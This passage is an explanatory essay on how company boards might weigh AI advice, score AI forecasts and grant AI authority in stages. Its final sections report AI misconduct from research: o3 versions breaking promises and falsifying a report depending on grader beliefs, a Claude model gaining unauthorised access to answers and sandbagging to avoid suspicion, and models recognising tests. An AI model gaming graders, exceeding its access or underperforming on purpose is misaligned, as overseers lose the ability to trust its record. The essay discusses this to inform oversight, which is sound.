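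Low thinks many directors may already be quietly using public chatbots to prepare for meetings. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) gives some idea of how much this could sway their judgement. In its experiment, 69 people made forecasts about a city's services, received advice, and then revised their forecasts. When the advice came from two sources labelled as AI, participants gave their first forecast only about a third of the weight in the revised one. An experienced director would probably hold on to more of their own opinion about a familiar industry, but a chief executive would still be mistaken to treat an answer prepared with a chatbot as independent.

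Liu and Sinchaisri also analyse how an adviser should behave if the person they advise might consult an AI too. In their model, the adviser does best by exaggerating in the opposite direction from the AI. Suppose a finance director thinks a takeover target is worth $100 million and knows the AI's estimate will be $120 million. The chief executive also starts from $100 million and trusts all three opinions equally. If the chief executive is certain to consult the AI, the finance director can report $80 million, and the average will be $100 million. If there is only a 50% chance, the best report is about $94 million. The chief executive will then settle on about $97 million without the AI or $105 million with it, and neither is the $100 million the finance director wanted.

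Real directors may not calculate like this, but some will overstate an objection if they expect the AI to contradict it. The chief executive could reduce this temptation by announcing in advance when the AI will give its estimate and how much weight it will get. Some temptation will remain, because a director who knows the weight can work out how much to exaggerate. Scoring the directors' estimates afterwards helps, since a director who believes $100 million but reports $80 million will look inaccurate.

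### How people weigh AI advice in practice

Researchers often measure reliance on advice by how far people move towards it, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the weight of advice. Someone who first estimates $100 million, receives advice of $120 million and settles on $105 million has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. Good reliance means following advice when it helps and ignoring it when it doesn't, so neither a high nor a low weight is wrong in itself.

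There is evidence that people can give an algorithm's advice too little weight or too much. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people discounted an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it was more accurate than people, an effect known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people were more likely to follow the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which is called algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field, so experienced directors may be more inclined to give AI too little weight.

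These findings are compatible, because a board could trust an AI too much at first and then stop trusting it altogether after one embarrassing failure. But one failure should not change the AI's weight much. If it has been right 70 times out of 100 and then makes another mistake, its weight under Nitzan and Paroush's rule falls from about 2.1 directors to 2.0.

Executives, too, can rely on AI too much. In a 2025 experiment reported in Harvard Business Review, more than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed it with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who had used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts than those who had talked to colleagues. A single company's share price is a narrow test and very hard to predict, and ChatGPT has improved since.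 But the rise in confidence is worrying because a chief executive might take a confident director more seriously.

#### When people and AI work together

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a board does when it votes.

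It mattered a great deal who was the better judge to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same experiment:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
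| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

"When combinations of humans and AI are useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, found that combining people with AI improved on the better of the two when the people were better at the task alone, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems it reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The paper suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, while those who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. Directors with a poor record of judging acquisitions are therefore probably also poor at deciding when to ignore an AI that judges acquisitions better than they do.

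The results have hardly changed with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 later papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers checked only small samples by hand, so the agents may have misread some papers, but the agreement with the earlier review makes a large error less likely.

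People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for letting the AI estimate what will happen while the directors supply missing facts and decide on aims. However, the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so the review can't show that dividing it caused the improvement.

None of this means that a chief executive should leave the directors out. Most of these experiments let people decide how far to follow the AI, so they measure how well people combine advice in practice, and a simple calculation may combine it better. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which a plain average of human and AI forecasts was more accurate than a forecast the AI produced after seeing the human one. The research used early models, such as GPT-4, and current models might combine opinions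 better. But an average also lets everyone see how much weight each opinion received.

### When the AI argues its case

People's stated trust in an AI is a poor measure of how much it influences them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody before deciding on it. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more flattering, but donations did not differ between the groups.

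An AI that sets out to persuade can have much more effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to research the issues and could earn cash prizes. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

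The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it produced them almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

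A director might raise a sound objection in two sentences and the AI might reply with a page of figures. The chief executive may then think the AI has the stronger case simply because its answer is longer. This effect is probably smaller in a boardroom than it was in the study, though not necessarily zero. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and directors and chief executives know more about business than the participants knew about policy. They also talk in person, often after years of working together, while the participants were strangers exchanging text.

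Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. That decline would not help a board that voted on the day of the discussion. A better safeguard is to collect the AI's estimate before its arguments, and to limit those arguments to the length of a director's note. Someone should then check the few claims on which the recommendation depends.

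### A procedure for combining the views

For a large decision, such as an acquisition, the chief executive could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what everyone has to predict, with a date on which the result will be known. List the questions about aims separately, such as how many job losses the board would accept.
2. Fix the weights. Without a long record, give half to the directors' average and half to the AI.
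3. Ask each director for an estimate, a range and the main facts behind it. They should do this alone and before consulting any AI, or disclose that they have already done so.
4. Give the AI the same papers, but not the directors' estimates or the chief executive's opinion, and record its answer.
5. Show everyone the estimates. Let the directors and the AI exchange facts that the others lacked, and correct the estimates for those facts only.
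6. Combine the corrected estimates with the weights from the second step, and let the board decide in the light of its aims.

Someone other than the chief executive, such as the company secretary, should collect the answers, because the chief executive usually wants the proposal to succeed.

Suppose the asking price for a target is $105 million. The directors' average estimate is $112 million and the AI's is $96 million, so the combined figure is $104 million and the deal looks slightly too expensive. But the directors knew that the target's largest customer had agreed to renew its contract, which wasn't in the AI's papers. Given this information, the AI raises its estimate to $102 million. The combined figure becomes $107 million, and the price now looks fair. The directors could still refuse, because a $2 million margin may not be worth the disruption to staff.

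The third step is the weakest, since nobody can stop a director from asking a chatbot at home. The company can make it easier for directors to admit this by treating disclosure as routine and leaving their estimates out of the human average. If too few independent estimates remain, the chief executive could ask a former director or an outside specialist who has not seen the AI's answer.

The procedure takes too long to use for the many routine items on a board's agenda. The chief executive can still reject the combined figure, but should write down the reason before the outcome is known, naming a fact or an aim that the figure leaves out. "I wasn't convinced" is not enough, because it may only mean that somebody else argued better.

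## What record would justify giving an AI more weight over time?

An AI that starts with the same weight as the directors' average should gain more once it has forecast better than they have on the same questions, often enough that luck is unlikely to explain it. Major board decisions are too rare to provide this evidence. A company can gather it faster by scoring forecasts on smaller questions that resolve within months, and can then extend the AI's authority in stages, beginning with votes that do not count. The main obstacle is that suppliers keep replacing their models, and a new version may be worse than the one that was scored.

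### How a record changes an estimate

A board has to start from a guess. Suppose it expects an AI to be right on 60% of yes-or-no decisions, and holds this opinion about as firmly as if it had already seen ten cases, six right and four wrong. Statisticians call this starting point Beta(6, 4), a distribution over the values that the AI's true accuracy could have. To update it, the board adds the right calls to the first number and the wrong calls to the second. The expected accuracy is then

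(6 + right calls) / (10 + all calls).

If the AI gets 16 of its first 20 decisions right, the distribution becomes Beta(22, 8) and the expectation rises to 22/30, or 73%. This is lower than the observed 80% because the starting guess still provides a third of the evidence. A more sceptical board, which gave its starting guess of 60% the weight of a hundred past cases, would raise its estimate only to 63%. Both boards are reasonable, but each should write down its starting guess before the trial, or it will be tempted to choose one that fits its opinion of the result.

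After those 20 decisions, the first board should still assume about a 6% chance that the AI's true accuracy is 60% or less. The chance is higher if the board tried several systems and kept the best. If it tests ten AIs that are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets 16 or more out of 20. The winner should therefore have to pass a second test on new decisions.

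### Why major decisions are too few

Suppose a company knows that its directors are right 60% of the time and wants to find out whether an AI is right 70% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of approving an AI that is no better than the directors, and wants an 80% chance of recognising one that is right 70% of the time. The number of scored decisions it needs is about

(1.645√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842√(0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.1² ≈ 142,

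where 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A board that considers forty acquisitions in three years would need more than ten years. A board that considers three a year would need 47. If the company also had to estimate the directors' accuracy from the same decisions, and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, it would need about 280.

A much better AI is easier to recognise. If it were right 80% of the time, about 35 decisions would be enough to show that it was better. So a board could recognise an outstanding AI within a few years, but telling a moderately better AI from an equal one by its major decisions would take longer than the careers of everyone involved.

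### Forecasts that resolve within months

Each major decision depends on several smaller predictions, which the company can score instead of the decision itself. Before a board votes on an acquisition, for example, the AI and each director could give separate probabilities that the competition authority will clear the deal by June, that the target's largest customer will renew in September, and that more than a tenth of the target's engineers will leave within six months.

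A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If a forecaster really believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

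The last term does not depend on *q*, so the forecaster does best by stating *p*. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Using the plain difference between forecast and outcome as the penalty looks sensible but is not proper, because someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

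According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic one. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite when an event given a 0% chance happens. A board worried about overconfidence might like that, although a single mistaken 0% would outweigh years of good forecasts.

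The forecasts should also be well calibrated. Of 50 events to which the AI gave an 80% chance, about 40 should happen, and anything from 35 to 45 is consistent with good calibration. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 70% of a company's projects finish on time, an AI that gives every project a 70% chance will be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts won't help anyone tell which projects are likely to be late. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish between projects in this way.

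Ten major decisions a year with eight forecasts each would provide 80 results. These contain less information than 80 independent results, because forecasts about the same deal tend to fail together. If the correlation between results from the same deal is 0.2, the 80 contain as much information as about 33 independent results (80 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.2), which is still over three times as much as ten verdicts on whole deals. The company could collect more results by adding routine forecasts of sales, costs and completion dates from all its divisions.

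This does not entirely replace scoring whole decisions, because an AI might be excellent at predicting whether a customer will renew but poor at judging whether two companies should merge.

### Adjusting the weights after each result

Computer scientists have a well-studied method, called multiplicative weights, for deciding how much to trust several judges as their results come in. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe a simple version for yes-or-no questions:

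1. Give every judge a weight of 1.
2. For each decision, add up the weights on each side and follow the heavier side.
3. Once the outcome is clear, multiply the weight of every judge who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a number no larger than one half.

With η at one half, each mistake halves a judge's weight. Suppose that after 40 decisions an AI has made 12 mistakes and each of ten directors has made 16. The AI then has 16 times the weight of any director and can outvote all ten together. The rule for combining votes at a single moment would give an AI with this accuracy only about twice a director's weight. The results differ so much because multiplicative weights is designed to do nearly as well as the best single judge, without knowing in advance who that is, rather than to get the most out of combining the judges' votes.

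The method comes with a guarantee. If the best of *n* judges makes *m* mistakes, the method makes at most

2(1 + η)*m* + (2 ln *n*)/η.

This limit holds for any pattern of outcomes, even if the judges' mistakes are related. But for the AI and ten directors, it is 36 + 9.6, or about 46 mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only forty decisions.

A version called Hedge does better by following each judge with a probability proportional to that judge's weight. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that a well-tuned Hedge makes on average at most √(*T* ln *K* / 2) more mistakes than the best of *K* judges over *T* decisions. With eleven judges and forty decisions, that is 6.9 extra mistakes. If the best judge made 12 mistakes, the company could therefore make almost 19 on average, compared with 20 from tossing a coin.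 Over 4,000 decisions, the limit is about 69 extra mistakes, which is less than 2% of the decisions. The guarantee is useful for setting prices every day, but a board will not make enough decisions in a generation to benefit from it.

Arora and colleagues prove that no other method can offer a substantially better guarantee. Their proof uses judges whose answers are effectively coin tosses. One of them will end up with a good record by luck, but no method could have identified that judge beforehand.

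Real boards rarely face conditions this bad. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out that the guarantee is often pessimistic, and that bolder strategies can do better when one judge is consistently better than the rest. The boldest strategy is to follow whoever has made the fewest mistakes so far, but it can fail badly. De Rooij and colleagues give an example in which two judges are wrong on alternate occasions, so that the leader is always the one about to make a mistake. Someone who follows the leader is wrong almost every time, even though each judge is right half the time. A company could get into similar trouble if an optimistic AI did well in booms, cautious directors did well in slumps, and the company handed control to each just as conditions turned against them.

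When the judges give probabilities, the company can use a simpler update, multiplying each judge's weight by the probability that judge gave to what happened. De Rooij and colleagues note that this is the same as Bayesian inference. Suppose the AI and the directors' average start with equal weights, the AI gives an event 80%, and the directors give it 60%. If the event happens, the weights become 57% and 43%. If it doesn't, they become 33% and 67%. If the event happened after eight of ten such forecasts, the AI would end up with 71% of the weight. That is a large change for ten results, so a cautious company would shift the weights only part of the way, especially if several of the forecasts concerned the same deal.

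### Advice the board rejected

All these calculations require the outcome of each piece of advice, but a company never sees the result of an acquisition it did not make. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses this problem, known as selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. Bail is a familiar example, because a court can see whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them.

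Suppose an AI recommends 30 acquisitions. The board makes 18 of them and 13 succeed, so the AI appears to be right 72% of the time. But its true success rate could be anywhere from 43% to 83%, depending on how many of the other 12 would have succeeded. To narrow this range, the company has to make assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate by assuming, in effect, that people chose between similar cases for reasons unrelated to how the cases would turn out. That would be reasonable if the directors had seen only the documents the AI saw, but not if they had rejected the 12 deals because they knew something bad about the sellers.

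De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' judgement to fill some of the gaps where they consistently agree. A board could similarly treat a deal as bad if all ten directors had independently opposed it. This would take little effort, but it would count the AI as wrong whenever the AI disagreed with a unanimous board, and a good AI would be most valuable in some of those cases.

Forecasts are safer to rely on when the board's choice does not affect the outcome, as with next year's copper price or a competitor's sales. The later success of a rejected acquisition target is less informative, because it might have done better or worse under the company's ownership. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes this general point about decisions that affect the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

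Rejected options can also distort an AI's advice. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, points out that a decision maker can score only the predictions about the option it chose. Suppose a company is choosing between a familiar market, where an AI gives success a 95% chance, and a new one, where it gives 60%. The AI's expected Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24, and lower is better. If its developers trained it to get the best score, it might learn to call the new market hopeless, because the company would then choose the familiar one and never test the other forecast.

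*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that getting honest forecasts about every option requires the decision maker to give each one some chance of being chosen, even those that look bad. A retailer could try a randomly chosen layout in a few shops, but no board would choose a merger at random, so this method works best for small decisions.

### Noisy, easy and outdated results

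Even when the company sees a deal's result, it may misjudge the decision, because events such as an economic boom or a war can change how an acquisition turns out. Suppose the verdict on a deal is wrong 20% of the time. An AI that is right on 70% of deals will then appear to be right on 62%, and directors who are right on 60% will appear to be right on 56%. The apparent gap is six points instead of ten, and the company needs about 420 scored decisions to detect it instead of 140. The company can reduce these errors by agreeing in advance what will count as success, such as the target's profit after three years compared with that of similar companies.

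Easy questions make any forecaster look good. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect score for predicting that the sun will rise is unimpressive, and concludes that forecasters can only be compared with each other. If 90% of a company's suppliers deliver on time, an AI that always says 90% will get a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), while a forecaster who correctly gives other events a 70% chance will average 0.21. The company should therefore compare the AI with the directors, and with a simple historical average, on the same questions.

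A record also goes out of date. Knowledge at Wharton reports that early language models lost accuracy as the gap grew between their training data and the events they were predicting. An AI that can search current news has less of this problem, but its record may still come entirely from years of cheap credit or peaceful trade. One remedy is to discount old results, which makes a change easier to notice but limits how much evidence the record can hold. If a company scores 50 forecasts a year and cuts the value of past results by 30% each year, the AI's record will never be worth more than about 167 forecasts.

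### Gaming the measure

An AI that only makes forecasts has few ways to affect the outcome. An AI with authority over sales could predict 10,000 orders for the quarter and then offer whatever discounts it needed to reach that number. The forecast would be accurate, but the discounts would leave the company poorer. So once an AI can act, the board should also measure profit, complaints and staff turnover, and should judge the AI's plans using forecasts made by someone else.

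People can also manipulate the record. A manager who wants the AI to gain influence could suggest questions it is likely to answer well, or end the trial after a lucky month. If a board tested an AI every month at the 5% significance level and promoted it the first time it passed, the board would have up to about a 46% chance of promoting an AI that was no better than the directors within a year. The company secretary or an outside firm should choose the questions, and the board should fix the decision date before the trial begins.

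Skipping the hard questions is another way to improve an average score. In an early 2026 Metaculus contest, two bots had averages high enough for the top five but had answered relatively few questions. Metaculus ranked competitors by total score, partly because a high average over a few questions may just be luck. A company could require an AI to answer every question, and score a refusal as if the AI had forecast the historical average.

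### How quickly the evidence can change

Metaculus has run contests between AI systems and a team of professional forecasters since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares the two sides' scores, with zero meaning that they did equally well and a negative score meaning that the professionals did better:

| Contest | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
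| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A board looking at these results in mid-2025 would have seen AI falling further behind, but within a year the gap had almost closed. The summer difference is far too small to show that either side was better (*p* = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

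The questions included several that a board might ask, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the AI team often won by more when it won, so counting wins would have hidden how close the contest was. The published margin of error also shows how hard it is to tell which of two good forecasters is better. If the true gap were 1.25 points and future questions varied as much as the 99 in the spring contest, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming it. About 30 questions would have been enough for the 20-point gap, given the variation seen in the second quarter of 2025.

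The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, changed just as fast. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he reversed that opinion a year later. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that makes forecasting AI, but the rankings are public. AI systems finished first and second, according to the news agency AFP.

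A good rank can depend on the comparison group. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a basic bot Metaculus ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the Summer 2025 Cup. Among entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it came 37th of 51.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion to Wilson's about the best systems, though it has to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests.) A company could use such results to choose its starting guess about an AI. It would still need its own record of the AI's judgement, because the contests are about public events and a board's hardest questions are about its own managers and customers.

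### How much of its record does a new version inherit?

Companies don't credit a new director with their predecessor's good decisions, but they are likely to be less strict with a new version of an AI, because it has nearly the same name and its supplier promises that it is better. On average it probably is, but there are exceptions. When Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions in spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and its successor GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, both at their high reasoning setting. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-5.2 may not be worse. But GPT-5.5 also ranks slightly below GPT-5.1 on the current leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*.

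The model is also only part of the system that produced the record. Developers add scaffolding, such as instructions, search tools and ways of combining several answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that when everyone uses a leading model, the scaffolding makes a much larger difference. A company that changes its system's sources or instructions may therefore have a new forecaster, even if it keeps the same model. Upgrading only the model may preserve much of what made the old system good.

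A sensible compromise is to count part of the old version's record towards the new one. Suppose the old version got 160 of 200 calls right. If the board counts a tenth of that record, it adds 16 right calls and 4 wrong ones to its original Beta(6, 4), which gives an expected accuracy of 73%. If the new version then gets only 12 of its first 20 calls right, the estimate falls to 68%. If the board had counted the whole record, the estimate would have started at 79% and fallen only to 77%, so the board would have been slow to notice a bad upgrade.

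The right fraction depends on how much upgrades usually change accuracy. If the old version was right 80% of the time, and past upgrades typically moved accuracy by 5 percentage points in either direction, the inherited record is worth at most about

(0.8 × 0.2) / 0.05² − 1 = 63 past cases,

even if the old version had made a million decisions. If upgrades typically moved accuracy by 10 points, it is worth only 15. A company can estimate the typical change by running several older versions on the same new questions. It should not rely on old questions for this, because the newer versions may have learned the answers in training.

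The company can also compare the two versions without waiting for outcomes, by giving both the same 200 current proposals. If they make the same recommendation on 190, their accuracy on those proposals can differ by no more than 5 percentage points, and the directors can examine the ten disagreements. If they disagree on 60, the old version's record is weak evidence about the new one, and the company should keep using the old version if the supplier still offers it.

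General forecasting ability is quick to retest. ForecastBench gives a new system a preliminary score after about ten days and a full ranking after 50, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes a small contest every two weeks. A company could require a new version to pass such a test before it receives any board papers, then spend a few months checking it on the company's own questions.

### From shadow votes to wider authority

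A company can limit the damage from a misleading record by giving the AI a little more authority at a time. The numbers in this example are for a large company and would need adjusting for another one:

| Stage | Evidence for moving up | Events that move the AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow votes | The equivalent of 150 independent forecasts over at least a year, with good calibration and a clearly better Brier score than the directors' average | The trial restarts if the AI invents evidence or has seen the directors' votes |
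| Advice on the record | Directors forecast better with its advice than without it for a year | Its advice changes with the chair's opinion, or it does worse than the directors over 100 forecasts |
| Bounded decisions | Better results than similar units under human managers for a full year, with no breach of its limits | It breaks a limit, hides information or loses more than an agreed amount |
| Wider authority | Each further increase needs another year of good results at the current level | A serious breach, a failed shutdown test, or conditions unlike any in its record |

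In a shadow vote, the AI records its vote before the board decides, but the vote does not count. The company secretary seals it until the directors have voted, so it cannot influence them. The AI must not see the directors' views either, for the same reason that Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Shadow votes cost little and require no change in the law. If Samruk-Kazyna had kept and published a year of them before giving SKAI a real vote, outsiders would have had some evidence of whether it deserved one. The disadvantage is that a company with an excellent AI gets no benefit from it during the trial.

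Once directors see the AI's advice, its record becomes harder to interpret, because its opinions have influenced theirs. The company can solve this by keeping the AI's advice sealed on a randomly chosen quarter of agenda items. If the directors forecast just as well on those items, the advice is not helping, however accurate it is. The choice needs to be random because a chair who decided when to consult the AI would probably do so on the hardest questions.

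At the third stage, the AI makes some decisions alone, such as reordering stock or renewing small contracts. These decisions should be easy to reverse and frequent enough to produce the 140 results within weeks, rather than the many years a board would take. To compare the AI with human managers, the company can also assign some regions to each at random. Spending limits should cover the total as well as each decision, because an AI that may spend $50,000 at a time and makes 400 purchases a month could spend $20 million. The company should also look for split purchases, since five orders of $40,000 from one supplier may be an attempt to avoid the limit.

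An AI should not lose its position at any stage over an ordinary wrong forecast, because even an excellent forecaster makes many of them. But a single case of breaking a limit or concealing information is enough to justify moving the AI back while the company investigates, because it shows that the board's controls may not work. A new version should normally go back one stage until it has passed the company's tests, and all the way to shadow votes if its judgements often differ from its predecessor's. If every upgrade meant starting again, hardly any AI would reach the third stage before its supplier replaced it.

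The evidence is weakest for giving an AI wider authority, such as running a division or casting a real vote where the law permits. An AI that is good at buying stock may be bad at deciding which business to be in, so only part of its record should count when it moves to a new kind of decision or is replaced by a new version. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out. If an AI makes 300 decisions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures). An AI that failed at that rate and made 300 decisions a year would cause an average of three serious failures a year. Good results also don't reveal an AI's motives, which might matter only once it had enough power to act on them. So even after years of success, the board should keep a limit on how much the AI can lose before a person has to approve its next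 decision.

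## If an AI judged better than people, what reasons would remain against giving it power?

An AI could judge better than any director or chief executive and still be a bad choice for either job. It might pursue aims the board never intended, favour the company that built it, or become impossible to replace. Staff and customers might also refuse to accept it. Human executives cause some of the same problems, so these objections matter most where an AI would be worse than a person or harder to control.

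### The case for handing over

If an AI makes better decisions than the chief executive, shareholders lose money for as long as the board keeps the chief executive in charge. Staff lose too if the company makes a disastrous acquisition that the AI would have refused. An AI can read every contract and work at any hour without getting tired, and it has no bonus to increase or career to protect.

Human executives do have such interests. They may buy a company because they want to run a bigger one, or postpone a painful closure until after they retire. Friendship may also sway directors, as in Block's purchase of Tidal. A board should therefore compare an AI with the people it could realistically hire, who will not be perfectly loyal either.

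Saving the chief executive's pay would matter much less than making better decisions. Suppose a hypothetical company has revenue of $20 billion, profit of $1 billion and a chief executive who costs $20 million a year. Replacing the chief executive with an AI that cost nothing would raise profit by 2%. If the AI's decisions also raised the profit margin from 5% to 5.5%, profit would rise by another $100 million, or 10%. If investors value the company at 15 times its profit, the higher margin alone would raise its value from $15 billion to $16.5 billion.

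That gap would put pressure on boards that did not want an AI. A bidder could offer shareholders 5% more than the market price, appoint the AI, and keep half of the $1.5 billion gain. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect similar pressure throughout the economy. They argue that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that give AI substantial control, possibly until they can no longer compete. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers also have to pay taxes and meet minimum standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI.

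The extra profit might not last. If every competitor appointed an equally good AI, customers would get much of the benefit through lower prices. But a company that went back to a human chief executive would then fall behind, so companies could be under pressure to keep their AIs even after the extra profit had gone.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has applied this reasoning to his own job. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview released in November 2025, he said "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggested that an AI might run parts of the company, and Altman replied that he meant "the whole thing". He thought that one day an AI would clearly be able to do his job much better than he could. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual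 succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he still planned to hand OpenAI over to an AI eventually, and told Forbes that he "would never stand in the way of that".

Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people make the same case for society as a whole, comparing decisions with driving. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. The comparison works well for reordering stock, which has a clear aim and quick results, but less well for a chief executive's largest decisions. Passengers choose where a car goes, and almost everyone agrees that it should not crash, but people disagree about what a company should aim for.

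### Why good results do not prove loyalty

An AI that pursues the shareholders' interests and an AI that only pursues a good assessment from the board will make the same decisions as long as the board rewards the right things and can see everything that matters. They will behave differently once the board measures the wrong thing or stops looking. The board therefore cannot tell which kind of AI it has from even a long record of good decisions.

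Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a way to tell the two apart. Language models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one such training run and proceeded as follows:

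1. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles.
2. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse.
3. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it.

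The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the later version looks more honest than the earlier one, so a board that tested both under those conditions would choose the later one. But the later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier one's on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

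These results come from a single training run of an old model, without the safety training a developer would normally add, and most of the tasks were short programming ones. They don't show that current models would break promises to a board. But a board is a grader too, because it sets targets, reviews results and decides whether to keep using the AI. An AI trained to satisfy graders might cut customer complaints by improving the product, or by making the complaints form harder to find.

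A board could try to test an AI's loyalty by staging a temptation, such as a bribe from a fictitious supplier. This may not work, because some models recognise such tests. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a choice between the grader's preference and the user's as a test, and siding with the user. They also cite a case Anthropic documented, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An AI that did this during a trial would corrupt the record the board planned to rely on.

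#### How often agents cheat

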